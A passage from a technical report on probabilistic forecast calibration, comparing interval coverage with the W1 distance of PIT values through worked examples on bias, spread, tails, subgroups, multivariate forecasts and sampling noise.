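A theorem in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) bounds a coverage error by a W1 distance with no factor of 2 and no square root, but that W1 distance is different from the one in this report.

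Conformal prediction sets the width of prediction intervals from a forecaster's errors on n earlier cases, called the calibration sample. A common version uses the k-th smallest absolute error as the margin on each side of a new prediction. The share of new outcomes that fall within this margin varies with the calibration sample. If the cases are independent draws from one continuous distribution, this share has a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With n = 30 and a target of 90%, k is 28, and about 15% of calibration samples give a margin that covers less than 85% of new outcomes.

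When the cases depend on each other, or conditions change after calibration, realised coverage no longer follows the beta distribution. Ramos and colleagues measure W1 between its actual distribution and the beta distribution, and prove that average coverage differs from k/(n + 1) by at most this W1. The bound holds because average coverage is the mean of realised coverage, k/(n + 1) is the mean of the beta distribution, and the means of two distributions never differ by more than their W1.

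Applied to PIT values, the same argument shows that their mean differs from 0.5 by at most W1. It doesn't put the same limit on the error in an interval's coverage, because coverage is a difference between two values of G, not the mean of the PIT values. When W1 is 0.01, a 90% interval might cover 70% of outcomes rather than between 89% and 91%.

### Exact coverage with a large W1

Suppose that the PIT values have density 2u, so that high values are common and low ones are rare. Then G(u) = u², and coverage at level b is

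((1 + b)² − (1 − b)²)/4 = b.

Every central interval has exactly the right coverage. But the curve lies below the diagonal everywhere, and

W1 = ∫₀¹ (u − u²) du = 1/6,

a third of the largest possible value.

These PIT values would arise if a forecaster issued the right distribution for one day's temperature, but the recorded outcome was the higher of the temperatures on two independent days. If F is the forecast CDF, the chance that both temperatures are at most x is F(x)², which gives G(u) = u². If the forecast is normal with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, the outcomes have a mean of 21.7 °C and a standard deviation of 2.5 °C. The forecast is too cold, which lowers coverage, and too wide, which raises it, and the two effects cancel at every level. But the outcome is above the 90% interval on 9.75% of occasions and below it on 0.25%, instead of 5% each.

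The same cancellation occurs whenever the densities at u and 1 − u add up to 2. In the most extreme case, every outcome is above the forecast median and the PIT values are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. All central intervals still have perfect coverage, but W1 is 0.25. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) describes the "area metric" that engineers use to validate computer models, which is the same integral as W1. It points out that the metric becomes large in the opposite case, when observations are consistently below the model's predictions and the PIT values therefore lie between 0 and 0.5.

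Valentin considers this blind spot an advantage for certifying safety. He proposes a test that accepts cautious forecasts, because it rejects a forecaster only if central coverage is too low at some level. He calls the test "effectively blind to bias", but a bias without extra width does lower coverage. With 365 forecasts, the test rejects if coverage is more than 6.4 points too low at any level. A constant bias of half a standard deviation lowers coverage by at most 5.8 points, so it would often pass. A bias of a full standard deviation lowers coverage by up to 20.7 points, so the test would reject it. The ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on unfolded PIT values would easily detect even the smaller bias, which produces a gap of 19.7 points against a threshold of 7.1.

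When a forecaster fails the test, Valentin recommends widening all the forecasts until they pass. This can restore coverage without removing bias. Suppose that outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and that the forecast is N(0.5, 1). The 90% interval covers 85.8% of outcomes. Raising the forecast's standard deviation to 1.12 brings coverage to 90%, but 9.0% of outcomes are below the interval and 1.0% above it. W1 barely changes, from 0.138 to 0.131. An engineer who cares only about low outcomes, such as a beam failing under a light load, would still see nearly twice as many outcomes below the interval as the 5% the forecast implies.

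Counting misses on each side separately solves the problem. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) plots the coverage of central intervals next to the coverage of quantiles, which is the share of outcomes below each quantile. It also reports a bias score between −1 and 1, which for a continuous forecast is 1 − 2F(y). In the two-day example, only 0.25% of outcomes are below the 5% quantile and the average bias score is −1/3, so quantile coverage and the bias score would both reveal the error.

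The distinction also matters for the area between a calibration curve and the diagonal, which *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) calls the "miscalibration area". This area is W1 if the curve shows the coverage of quantiles, and the average coverage error if it shows the coverage of central intervals. In the two-day example, W1 is 1/6 and the average coverage error is 0.

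Correct coverage at one level is much weaker evidence of calibration than correct coverage at every level. Suppose outcomes follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the forecast is a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation. The 90% interval covers 90.2% of outcomes, but the 50% interval covers 61.5% and the 99% interval covers 97.4%. The 99% interval therefore misses more than twice as often as it should. W1 is 0.037, about the same as for a normal forecast whose standard deviation is 20% too small.

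### A small W1 with bad tails

Now suppose that 2% of PIT values are at 0, 2% are at 1 and the remaining 96% are uniform. In other words, one outcome in 25 lies beyond everything the forecast considered possible. Between the ends, G(u) = 0.02 + 0.96u, so the gap D(u) = 0.02 − 0.04u falls steadily from 0.02 to −0.02, and the area consists of two triangles:

W1 = 2 × ½ × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.

This W1 is 2% of the largest possible value, but the 99% interval covers only 0.96 × 99% = 95.04% of outcomes, so it misses about five times as often as it should. The normal forecast with a standard deviation 6% too small has the same W1, but its 99% interval covers 98.4% of outcomes.

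If the extra misses fall just outside the 99% interval instead of at the extremes, W1 can be even smaller, at 0.0004, while the interval still misses five times as often as it should.

W1 is insensitive to tails because it measures distance on the probability scale, where the lowest 0.5% of a forecast has a width of only 0.005. Under a normal forecast with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C, a temperature of 10.7 °C has a PIT value of about one in a thousand, and 5.7 °C about one in a million. These two outcomes have almost the same effect on W1, even though they are very different for a gardener or a power grid operator.

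In this example, coverage at the 99% level detects the problem, whereas coverage at the 50% level would be 48%, which might be dismissed as rounding. Analysts who care about extremes should report coverage at extreme levels. Even that may not be enough, because *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* stresses that forecasts with perfectly uniform PIT values can still be miscalibrated for extreme events.

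### Opposite rankings

Coverage and W1 can also rank two forecasters differently. Suppose again that outcomes follow N(0, 1). One forecaster issues N(0.5, 1), which has the right spread but a mean half a standard deviation too high. The other issues N(0, 0.8²), which has the right mean but is 20% too narrow.

The narrow forecast has a much lower W1 than the biased forecast (0.035 against 0.138), but the biased forecast's 90% interval has coverage closer to 90% (85.8% against 81.2%). The last three columns of the table, which give the coverage of the 50%, 90% and 99% central intervals, show that this disagreement isn't specific to the 90% level.

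| Forecast and outcomes | W1 | 50% interval | 90% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0.5, 1), outcomes N(0, 1) | 0.138 | 44.9% | 85.8% | 98.0% |
| N(0, 0.8²), outcomes N(0, 1) | 0.035 | 41.1% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| N(0, 1.25²), outcomes N(0, 1) | 0.035 | 60.1% | 96.0% | 99.9% |
| Normal, outcomes Laplace | 0.037 | 61.5% | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| PIT density 2u | 0.167 | 50.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
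| 2% of PIT values at each extreme | 0.010 | 48.0% | 86.4% | 95.0% |

The average coverage over all levels explains why. Suppose the level b is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For a symmetric forecast, the distance from the centre to either end of the central interval at level b has the same distribution as the distance from the centre to a random draw from the forecast. The average coverage is therefore the probability that the outcome is closer to the centre than a random draw is. For a calibrated forecast, this probability is one half.

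If only the spread is wrong, coverage errs in the same direction at every level, and the average error is exactly 2 W1. Since arctan(s) and arctan(1/s) add up to π/2, the earlier formula for a forecast with standard deviation s becomes

W1 = |arctan(1/s)/π − 1/4|.

For s = 0.8 this gives 0.035.

Now take a forecast with the right spread and a bias of m standard deviations. Let Z be the outcome and m + V the random draw, where Z and V are independent and both follow N(0, 1). The outcome is closer when (Z − m)² ≤ V², that is, when V − Z + m and V + Z − m have the same sign. These are independent normal variables, and they are positive with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p = Φ(m/√2). They have the same sign with probability 2p(1 − p). Since W1 = p − ½ for a constant bias, the average coverage is

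2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2 W1².

A pure error in spread therefore changes average coverage by 2 W1, and a pure bias changes it by 2 W1². The biased forecast has a W1 of 0.138 and an average coverage error of 3.8 points, while the narrow one has a W1 of 0.035 and an error of 7.0 points. The difference is more extreme for small biases, because halving the bias roughly halves W1 but cuts the loss of coverage to about a quarter.

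The CRPS ranks these forecasts as W1 does, averaging 0.564 for the true distribution, 0.570 for the narrow forecast and 0.634 for the biased one. The coverage ranking is still right for some purposes. Someone who pays a penalty whenever an outcome leaves a fixed-level interval would lose less often with the biased forecast, whose intervals are wider. But the bias would be easy to remove if noticed, and central coverage alone gives little reason to look for it.

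### What W1 leaves out about direction

W1 is the same whether a forecast's standard deviation is s or 1/s times the true one, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. For example, W1 is 0.035 for both s = 0.8, which is overconfident, and s = 1.25, which is underconfident. Coverage does distinguish them, because the 90% intervals cover 81.2% of outcomes in the first case and 96.0% in the second. W1 is also the same for forecasts that are half a standard deviation too high and half a standard deviation too low, but central coverage doesn't distinguish these, since the 90% intervals cover 85.8% of outcomes in both cases.

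Without the absolute value, the sign shows the direction of the miscalibration. For bias, the signed area between G and the diagonal is ½ minus the mean PIT value, so it is positive when forecasts are too high. For spread, the average of C(b) − b over all levels is positive when intervals are too wide. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a comparison of methods that estimate uncertainty in neural networks, drops the absolute value from its quantile calibration error, so a negative result indicates overconfidence.

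A signed average can be zero for a model that is overconfident in some cases and underconfident in others. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* found that this was rarely a problem in its experiments, because most models were wrong in the same direction for nearly all predictions, but it still reports both the signed and unsigned averages. The normal forecast of Laplace outcomes, for example, has an average signed error of +7.2 points, which suggests that its intervals are too wide, yet its 99% interval is too narrow.

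*Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging* (2026), a paper on estimating brain activity from sensors outside the head, reduces the risk by reporting the average absolute and signed errors in coverage, along with the largest overcoverage and undercoverage. For the Laplace example, the largest overcoverage is 12.4 points and the largest undercoverage is 1.7 points, so errors in both directions are visible.

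All four figures come from central intervals, however, so all four are zero when the PIT density is 2u. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* uses a signed measure of spread that averages (u − ½)² over the PIT values and subtracts 1/12. This measure is also zero for the density 2u, because (u − ½)² is the same for u and 1 − u. The error does show in the mean PIT value, which is 2/3 instead of 1/2 and is easy to compute from the PIT values.

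## What uniform PIT values do not prove

Coverage can miss an error that W1 detects, as it does for the PIT density 2u, but both can also miss the same error. Analysts usually compute coverage and W1 from PIT values pooled over all cases. Errors in opposite directions can cancel exactly in the pooled values, as they did in the forecasts for calm and unsettled days, and pooling more data doesn't reveal them.

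### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose a forecaster covers two weather stations, one on the coast and one in a valley, with half of the cases from each. Every forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The PIT values have density 6u(1 − u) on the coast, which is hump-shaped, and 2 − 6u(1 − u) in the valley, which is U-shaped. The two densities average to 1, so the pooled PIT values are uniform. But the separate densities imply that temperatures vary around the forecast mean with a standard deviation of 2.0 °C on the coast and 3.7 °C in the valley, so the forecasts are too wide for the coast and too narrow for the valley.

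At every u the two densities average to 1. The pooled PIT values are therefore uniform, W1 is 0 and every central interval has the right coverage. On the coast, however, the share of PIT values that are at most u is G(u) = 3u² − 2u³, so the 90% interval covers

G(0.95) − G(0.05) = 0.99275 − 0.00725 = 98.55%

of outcomes. The valley has to bring the average down to 90%, so its coverage is 81.45%. Someone who plans frost protection in the valley from these intervals would be surprised almost twice as often as the forecasts imply.

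Computing coverage separately for each station reveals this error, but coverage by subgroup doesn't always reveal miscalibration. Suppose another forecaster's PIT values have density 2u in summer and 2(1 − u) in winter. If the forecasts are again normal with a standard deviation of 3 °C, they are on average 1.7 °C too cold in summer and 1.7 °C too warm in winter, but central coverage is exactly right at every level in both seasons.

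| Cases | W1 | Coverage of the 90% interval | Outcomes below it | Outcomes above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0.0625 | 98.55% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Valley | 0.0625 | 81.45% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Both stations | 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Summer | 0.167 | 90% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Winter | 0.167 | 90% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Whole year | 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |

To find the seasonal error, the analyst has to split the record by season and use a measure that responds to bias, such as W1 or the mean PIT value. Computing W1 for each group would reveal the error in both examples, but only if the analyst chooses the right groups.

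### Marginal, probabilistic and auto-calibration

Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, arrange definitions of calibration by strength. One of them is probabilistic calibration, the uniformity of pooled PIT values. Two others matter here:

- A forecaster is marginally calibrated if, for every value y, the predicted probability of an outcome of at most y, averaged over all forecasts, equals the share of outcomes that are at most y.
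- A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, among the cases in which the forecaster issues a given distribution F, the outcomes follow F.

Auto-calibration implies both marginal and probabilistic calibration. If outcomes follow F whenever the forecaster issues F, the PIT values are uniform within each such set of cases, so they are still uniform when the sets are pooled. Marginal calibration follows from averaging the predicted probabilities over the sets. None of the other implications among the three holds, and Gneiting and Resin collect a counterexample to each.

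Their "unfocused" forecast is probabilistically calibrated but not marginally calibrated. In the town, the unfocused forecaster knows the weather pattern and therefore the true distribution, which is normal with mean m and a standard deviation of 3 °C. Each morning this forecaster tosses a coin and issues an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it, shifted 3 °C upwards for heads and 3 °C downwards for tails. If G is the true cumulative distribution function for the day, a short argument shows that the PIT values are uniform:

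1. On a heads day, the PIT value is at most u when the temperature is at most a, where ½G(a) + ½G(a − 3) = u.
2. On a tails day, it is at most u when the temperature is at most b, where ½G(b) + ½G(b + 3) = u. Setting b = a − 3 solves this equation.
3. Half of the days are heads days, so the share of PIT values that are at most u is ½G(a) + ½G(a − 3), which equals u.

The forecasts are too warm on heads days and too cold on tails days. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, central coverage is still exactly right on heads days and tails days separately, as it was in summer and winter. On heads days, 9.0% of outcomes fall below the 90% interval and 1.0% above it. Marginal calibration does fail, because the average predicted chance of a temperature above 30 °C is 3.3%, but only 2.3% of days are that warm.

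The "lopsided" forecast has the opposite fault. It moves probability across m at random, so that 85% lies above m on some days and 15% on others. The shifts cancel over many days, so the forecasts are marginally calibrated. But the PIT histogram is U-shaped, with a W1 of 0.072, and the 90% intervals cover 80.4% of outcomes.

A forecaster can pass both checks and still be wrong every time. Suppose a forecaster divides the possible temperatures into three bands of equal width (cold, mild and warm) and spreads probability evenly within each. Each day, the forecaster gives one band a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and each band is the favourite on a third of the days.

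| Favourite band | Predicted (cold, mild, warm) | What happens (cold, mild, warm) | PIT ≤ 0.25 | PIT ≤ 0.5 | PIT ≤ 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| Mild | 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Warm | 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Average | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The average row matches marginal calibration, and the last three columns average to exactly what uniform PIT values require. The distribution function of the PIT values is a straight line between those points, so W1 is 0. But when the forecaster favours the mild band, a mild day follows 80% of the time, not 50%. The 50% interval covers 80% of outcomes on those days and 35% on all others.

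Several definitions lie between these extremes. Threshold calibration means that, of all the days on which the forecaster gave, say, a 10% chance of more than 30 °C, a tenth were that warm. Quantile calibration means that, of all the days with a 95% quantile of, say, 30 °C, 95% had outcomes no higher. Under technical conditions, which include continuous distributions with a common range, Gneiting and Resin prove that the two are equivalent and imply marginal and probabilistic calibration. Neither implies auto-calibration. Checking either one requires a separate plot for each threshold or quantile level.

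*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off, in which stronger notions of calibration are harder to assess. Uniformity of PIT values is easy to check but is a weak requirement. The paper calls auto-calibration for real-valued outcomes "very difficult, if not impossible, to check", again because forecasts may never repeat. The difficulty disappears for events that either happen or don't, because the forecast is a single probability, and probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent. Dawid's check of rain forecasts therefore tests everything that auto-calibration requires.

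Even auto-calibration wouldn't rule out every error in the two-station example. If the forecaster's mean is 20 °C at both stations, the forecaster always issues the same distribution and the pooled outcomes follow it exactly, so the forecaster is auto-calibrated for the same reason as the climatological forecaster. Coverage is still 98.55% on the coast and 81.45% in the valley. If the means are 18 °C on the coast and 24 °C in the valley, the forecast identifies the station and auto-calibration fails. Gneiting and Resin deliberately leave additional information, such as the station, out of their definitions, in keeping with Dawid's prequential approach. A user in the valley, who knows where the station is, has reason to ask for calibration at that station too.

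### Coverage for particular cases

Conditional coverage is coverage for cases with a given input, such as a station, a date or a patient's age. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who gives each patient a 95% interval for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. The intervals could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is high enough to make up for it. Most patients would assume that the 95% applies to people like them.

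Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage for any distribution, provided that past and new cases are exchangeable. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result, by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for every distribution. When inputs vary continuously, no earlier patient is exactly like the new one. Without assumptions, no amount of data can rule out that outcomes at the new patient's exact input are very different from those at nearby inputs. A method that guarantees conditional coverage for all distributions must therefore produce intervals with infinite expected length at almost every such input. For example, a method can guarantee 95% conditional coverage by giving the whole number line with probability 95% and an empty interval otherwise, but these intervals contain no information about the patient's outcome.

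Even a weaker guarantee can require much wider intervals. Suppose the doctor wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. Intervals with 99.5% coverage overall achieve this, because they miss only 0.5% of all patients, and even if all the misses were in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, no method can do essentially better than this. If outcomes are normal around a known centre with constant spread, the intervals must then be at least 5.6 standard deviations wide on average, compared with 3.9 for ordinary 95% intervals. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimates of a conditional mean or median.

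The proof assumes that coverage must hold in every conceivable group, including groups that nobody would define in advance. Much more is possible with a limited list of groups. For each group containing the patient, Barber and colleagues find the margin of error needed for coverage in that group, and they use the largest. Whether the resulting intervals are reasonably narrow depends on how rich the list is, which they measure by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of points for which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If each group consists of the patients within some distance of a given patient, the dimension is one more than the number of measurements on each patient. With enough data relative to the dimension, the intervals are close to the best of their form. If the dimension exceeds about twice the number of data points, the analyst usually ends up with the simple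 fix.

Later methods reduce the drawbacks further. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) uses some randomisation to obtain exact coverage in every group on a finite list, even if the groups overlap. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows groups that depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, such as patients whose blood pressure fell substantially.

Detecting a failure of conditional coverage is also easier than ruling one out. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, test for failures by training a classifier to predict from the inputs whether an interval will contain its outcome. If the classifier beats a constant prediction of 90%, coverage must vary with the inputs or be wrong everywhere. With the two stations, the average squared error is 0.0900 for the constant prediction and 0.0827 for a classifier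 that has learned the coverage at each station. The difference, 0.0073, is the average squared gap between actual and nominal coverage. In the summer and winter example, the test finds nothing when applied to central intervals, because their coverage is right in both seasons. It would detect the bias if applied to the intervals below the 5% and 95% quantiles.

*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* makes a good argument for pooled checks despite these limits, for models that predict the output of a computationally intensive simulation at untried settings. Each setting has only one true output, and a normal predictive distribution gives some probability to every range of values, so a single output can't prove it wrong. But an analyst can draw many new settings at random, estimate coverage and PIT uniformity across them without assuming that the model is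 right, and reject the model if they are off. The new settings must be separate from the data used to build the model, because the model reproduces the known output exactly at any setting it has already seen, which makes coverage there 100% at every level.

The argument justifies pooled checks as tests that a forecaster must pass, but the result holds only for the mix of cases tested. If 70% of future cases come from the valley, coverage of the 90% intervals falls to 86.6% and W1 rises from 0 to 0.025, even though nothing changes at either station. The argument also supports checks by group, because an analyst with enough cases can estimate coverage and W1 in each group without a model.

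### Calibration for extreme outcomes

Forecasts with uniform PIT values can also be unreliable about extreme outcomes. Suppose that outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a forecaster predicts a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 half the time and from 0 to 2 the other half. The PIT values are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 for the first forecast and from 0 to 0.5 for the second, so together they are exactly uniform. But the forecaster gives outcomes above 0.9 an average chance of 30%, when only 10% of outcomes are that high, and gives outcomes above 1 an average chance of 25%, when none occur.

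Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define a separate property for extremes, which is a variant of a construction Allen and co-workers had used for fixed thresholds. For outcomes above a high threshold t, it has two conditions:

- **Occurrence.** Outcomes exceed t as often as the forecasts predict on average, so P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] is close to 1.
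- **Severity.** Among the outcomes above t, the excess PIT values (F(Y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)) are close to uniform.

The excess PIT value is the predicted probability that the outcome is no higher than the one observed, given that it exceeds t. Allen and colleagues call a forecaster probabilistically tail calibrated if both conditions hold in the limit as t approaches the largest possible outcome. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* states the conditions at a fixed threshold, which an analyst can check with a finite record, and also uses them as a training penalty.

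Each condition can hold without the other. A forecaster who gives every value above some point half its true probability has the right severity, because halving doesn't change the shape of the tail, but the occurrence ratio is 2. Allen and colleagues construct a "misinformed" forecaster for the reverse case. The outcome follows an exponential distribution whose mean varies at random from case to case, and the forecaster issues an exponential distribution whose mean varies in the same way but independently. Over many cases, the predicted chance of exceeding any threshold is right. But a very large outcome usually comes from a case with a large mean, which the forecaster doesn't know about, so the forecaster badly underestimates how far the outcome will exceed a high threshold, and almost all of the excess PIT values are close to 1.

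Allen and colleagues prove that neither probabilistic calibration nor probabilistic tail calibration implies the other. Auto-calibration implies tail calibration under technical conditions. Brehmer and Strokorb showed in 2019 that, for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail has an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen and colleagues show that using several scores together doesn't solve this problem.

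They also found the problem in forecasts of rain and snow, using 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. They statistically corrected a 51-member weather ensemble in two ways, once with a logistic distribution and once with a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, a common choice for extremes. Both corrections considerably improved the forecasts' overall calibration. An analyst relying on the usual checks would have accepted the logistic version, and its average CRPS was about 1% better than that of the GEV version. But its tails were too light, and its predictions of heavy precipitation were unreliable.

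For the GEV version, the statistical tests were less clear-cut than the plots. At thresholds of 10 mm and 15 mm, about the 99th and 99.5th percentiles, the tests decisively rejected both tail conditions, severity and occurrence, for every other method. For GEV, the p-values at 10 mm were 0.01 for severity and 0.13 for occurrence, and at 15 mm they were 0.83 and 0.04. The GEV forecasts were therefore much closer to tail calibration than the others, but they did not clearly pass.

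### Several outcomes at once

Many forecasts concern several numbers, such as the temperatures in two towns or the two components of the wind. PIT values computed separately for each number don't depend on how the numbers vary together. Suppose the true temperatures in two towns are normal with a standard deviation of 3 °C and a correlation of 0.8, and a forecaster issues the right distribution for each town but treats the towns as independent. The PIT values for both towns are uniform, but a power company that uses the average temperature to predict demand would get intervals for that average that are too narrow.

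| Quantity | Standard deviation in the forecast | True standard deviation | Coverage of the 90% interval | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in either town | 3.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 90% | 0 |
| Average of the towns | 2.1 °C | 2.8 °C | 78.0% | 0.046 |
| Difference between the towns | 4.2 °C | 1.9 °C | 99.98% | 0.116 |

Rosenblatt's chain of conditional distributions would detect the error, but, as Kock, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) note in *Calibrated Multivariate Regression with Localized PIT Mappings*, many complex models don't readily provide it. Ziegel and Gneiting (2013), in *Copula Calibration*, proposed a single number for each joint forecast. The obvious candidate is H(Y), the predicted probability that every component is at most as large as the one observed. Unlike an ordinary PIT value, H(Y) isn't uniform even if the forecast is right. For two independent components, H(Y) is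 the product of two uniform variables, and the probability that it is at most w is

K(w) = w(1 − ln w).

At w = 0.5 this is 85%. The Kendall distribution function K depends only on the forecast's copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how the components depend on each other. Applying K to H(Y) gives the copula PIT value, which is uniform if the forecast is the true distribution.

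Suppose the two towns always have the same PIT value, U, but the forecaster still assumes independence. Then H(Y) = U², and the copula PIT value is U²(1 − 2 ln U). It falls below 0.05 in 9.3% of cases and above 0.95 in 16.3%, instead of 5% each, even though each town's PIT values are uniform.

Ziegel and Gneiting applied copula PIT histograms to 19,282 two-day-ahead forecasts of wind over the Pacific Northwest in 2008. They compared two versions of a statistically corrected forecast that differed only in that one set the correlation between the two wind components to zero, so each component's PIT histogram was the same for both. The copula PIT histogram was visibly closer to flat for the version that kept the correlation.

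A non-flat copula PIT histogram is harder to interpret than an ordinary PIT histogram. Kock and colleagues point out that it mixes errors in the individual components with errors in their dependence, unless all the components are probabilistically calibrated. They recommend checking the PIT values of each component as well as the copula PIT values.

A more flexible approach is to choose a function that turns a set of numbers into one number, such as the average or the difference of the two temperatures, and then assess the forecast of that number. These are called pre-rank functions because meteorologists first used them to rank an outcome among the members of an ensemble. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) calls a forecast calibrated with respect to a pre-rank function if the resulting PIT values are uniform. It treats the copula PIT as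 a special case where the function is H. Each function tests only the feature it measures, so a forecast can pass with one and fail with another.

Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, therefore suggest using several simple functions, each with a clear meaning. The average of the components tests the forecast's location, and their variance tests its scale. For dependence, they divide the squared differences between components a fixed distance apart by that variance. A small ratio means components at that distance are similar. An analyst can then read the histogram for each feature like an ordinary PIT histogram.

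An older way to rank multivariate outcomes counts, for the outcome and for each ensemble member, how many of these vectors are no larger than it in every component, and then ranks the outcome by its count. With many components, hardly any vector is smaller than another in all of them, so nearly all the counts are equal. The usual procedure breaks ties at random, which makes the histogram nearly flat however bad the forecasts are.

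## Sampling noise, dependent forecasts and discrete PIT values

If a forecaster always issues the true distribution, W1 approaches 0 as the number of forecasts grows. With a finite number, the PIT values are never perfectly uniform, and 90% intervals rarely cover exactly 90% of outcomes. An analyst therefore has to know how much error chance alone produces before attributing the rest to the forecaster.

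### The W1 of a perfect forecaster

Suppose that a forecaster issues the true distribution n times and that the PIT values are independent and uniform. The average W1 follows in four steps:

1. The number of PIT values that are at most u has a binomial distribution, so the gap G(u) − u has mean 0 and variance u(1 − u)/n.
2. For large n the gap is approximately normal. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), so the average size of the gap at u is √(2/π) · √(u(1 − u)/n).
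3. W1 adds up the sizes of the gaps from 0 to 1. The integral of √(u(1 − u)) is the area of half a disc with radius ½, which is π/8.
4. The average W1 is therefore

E[W1] ≈ √(2/π) · (π/8) / √n = √(2π)/(8√n) ≈ 0.313/√n.

The approximation is good even for small samples. The exact average is 1/3 for a single forecast, and the error is below 1% by n = 10.

For large n, the curve √n(G(u) − u) behaves like a random curve called a Brownian bridge, and √n · W1 behaves like the area between the bridge and the horizontal axis. The bridge is built from Brownian motion, a random path W(t) whose changes over separate stretches of time are independent and normal. Subtracting t·W(1) from the path between t = 0 and t = 1 makes it end at 0, where it began. The bridge has mean 0, and the lecture notes *Weak Convergence of Probability Measures* (2020) give its covariance between times s ≤ t as s(1 − t). Its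 variance at t is therefore t(1 − t), which matches step 1. Cohen, Tegnér and Wiesel (2019), in *Bounding quantiles of Wasserstein distance between true and empirical measure*, use the general version of the large-n result, which holds for any distribution on [0, 1].

The Brownian bridge gives the whole distribution of W1 as well as its average. *Brownian excursion area, Wright's constants in graph enumeration, and other Brownian areas* (Janson, 2007) collects formulas for the moments and distributions of Brownian areas. The absolute area under the bridge has a mean of 0.313, a standard deviation of 0.136 and a 95th percentile of about 0.58.

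The sampling error of coverage is simpler. If an interval's true coverage is b, the share of n independent outcomes that fall inside it has a standard error of √(b(1 − b)/n), which is 0.3/√n when b = 0.9.

| Forecasts | Average W1 | W1 exceeded 5% of the time | Standard error, 50% interval | Standard error, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.18 | 15.8 points | 9.5 points |
| 31 | 0.056 | 0.10 | 9.0 points | 5.4 points |
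| 100 | 0.031 | 0.058 | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.018 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.0031 | 0.0058 | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

The ten PIT values in the worked example have a W1 of 0.0764. A perfect forecaster averages 0.099 over ten forecasts and would do worse than the example roughly two thirds of the time. The example's 90% intervals covered seven of the ten outcomes, and a perfect forecaster covers seven or fewer 7% of the time. Neither result is good evidence of miscalibration.

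With 100 forecasts, coverage and W1 detect different faults in the two earlier forecasts, which they rank in opposite orders when outcomes follow N(0, 1). The narrow forecast, N(0, 0.8²), has a 90% interval that covers 81.2% of outcomes, nearly three standard errors below 90%, but its W1 of 0.035 is barely above the noise. The biased forecast, N(0.5, 1), has a W1 of 0.138, more than twice the 5% threshold, but its coverage of 85.8% is only 1.4 standard errors below 90%.

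The noise in W1 is the same whether the forecasts concern rainfall or share prices, because a perfect forecaster's PIT values are uniform in either case. This is an advantage of measuring the distance on the probability scale. *Stone's theorem for distributional regression in Wasserstein distance* (2023) reviews a result by Bobkov and Ledoux that the average W1 between a sample and its distribution F shrinks at the rate 1/√n exactly when the integral of √(F(1 − F)) is finite. This integral is π/8 for uniform values, as in step 3, but it can be infinite for outcomes with very heavy tails measured in their own units.

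### Judging an observed W1

The same W1 can be a good result on a small test set and a poor one on a large one. In the regression tests of Yadav and colleagues, one dataset had only 31 test points in each random train-test split. They calculate that a calibrated forecaster would have an average W1 of 0.056 on one split and 0.013 on all 20 splits pooled, so they report the pooled figure. Both values agree with 0.313/√n, for n = 31 and n = 620.

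The pooled value is probably too low, though. If 31 points are a tenth of the data, the dataset has only about 310 rows, so each row appears in about two test sets on average. If a row had the same PIT value every time, the 620 values would be equivalent to about 210 independent ones, and the average for a calibrated forecaster would be about 0.021. Because the model is retrained for each split, a row's PIT value can change, so the right figure is between the pooled value and 0.021.

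The most reliable way to judge a W1 is to simulate the null hypothesis, which is that the forecasts are right:

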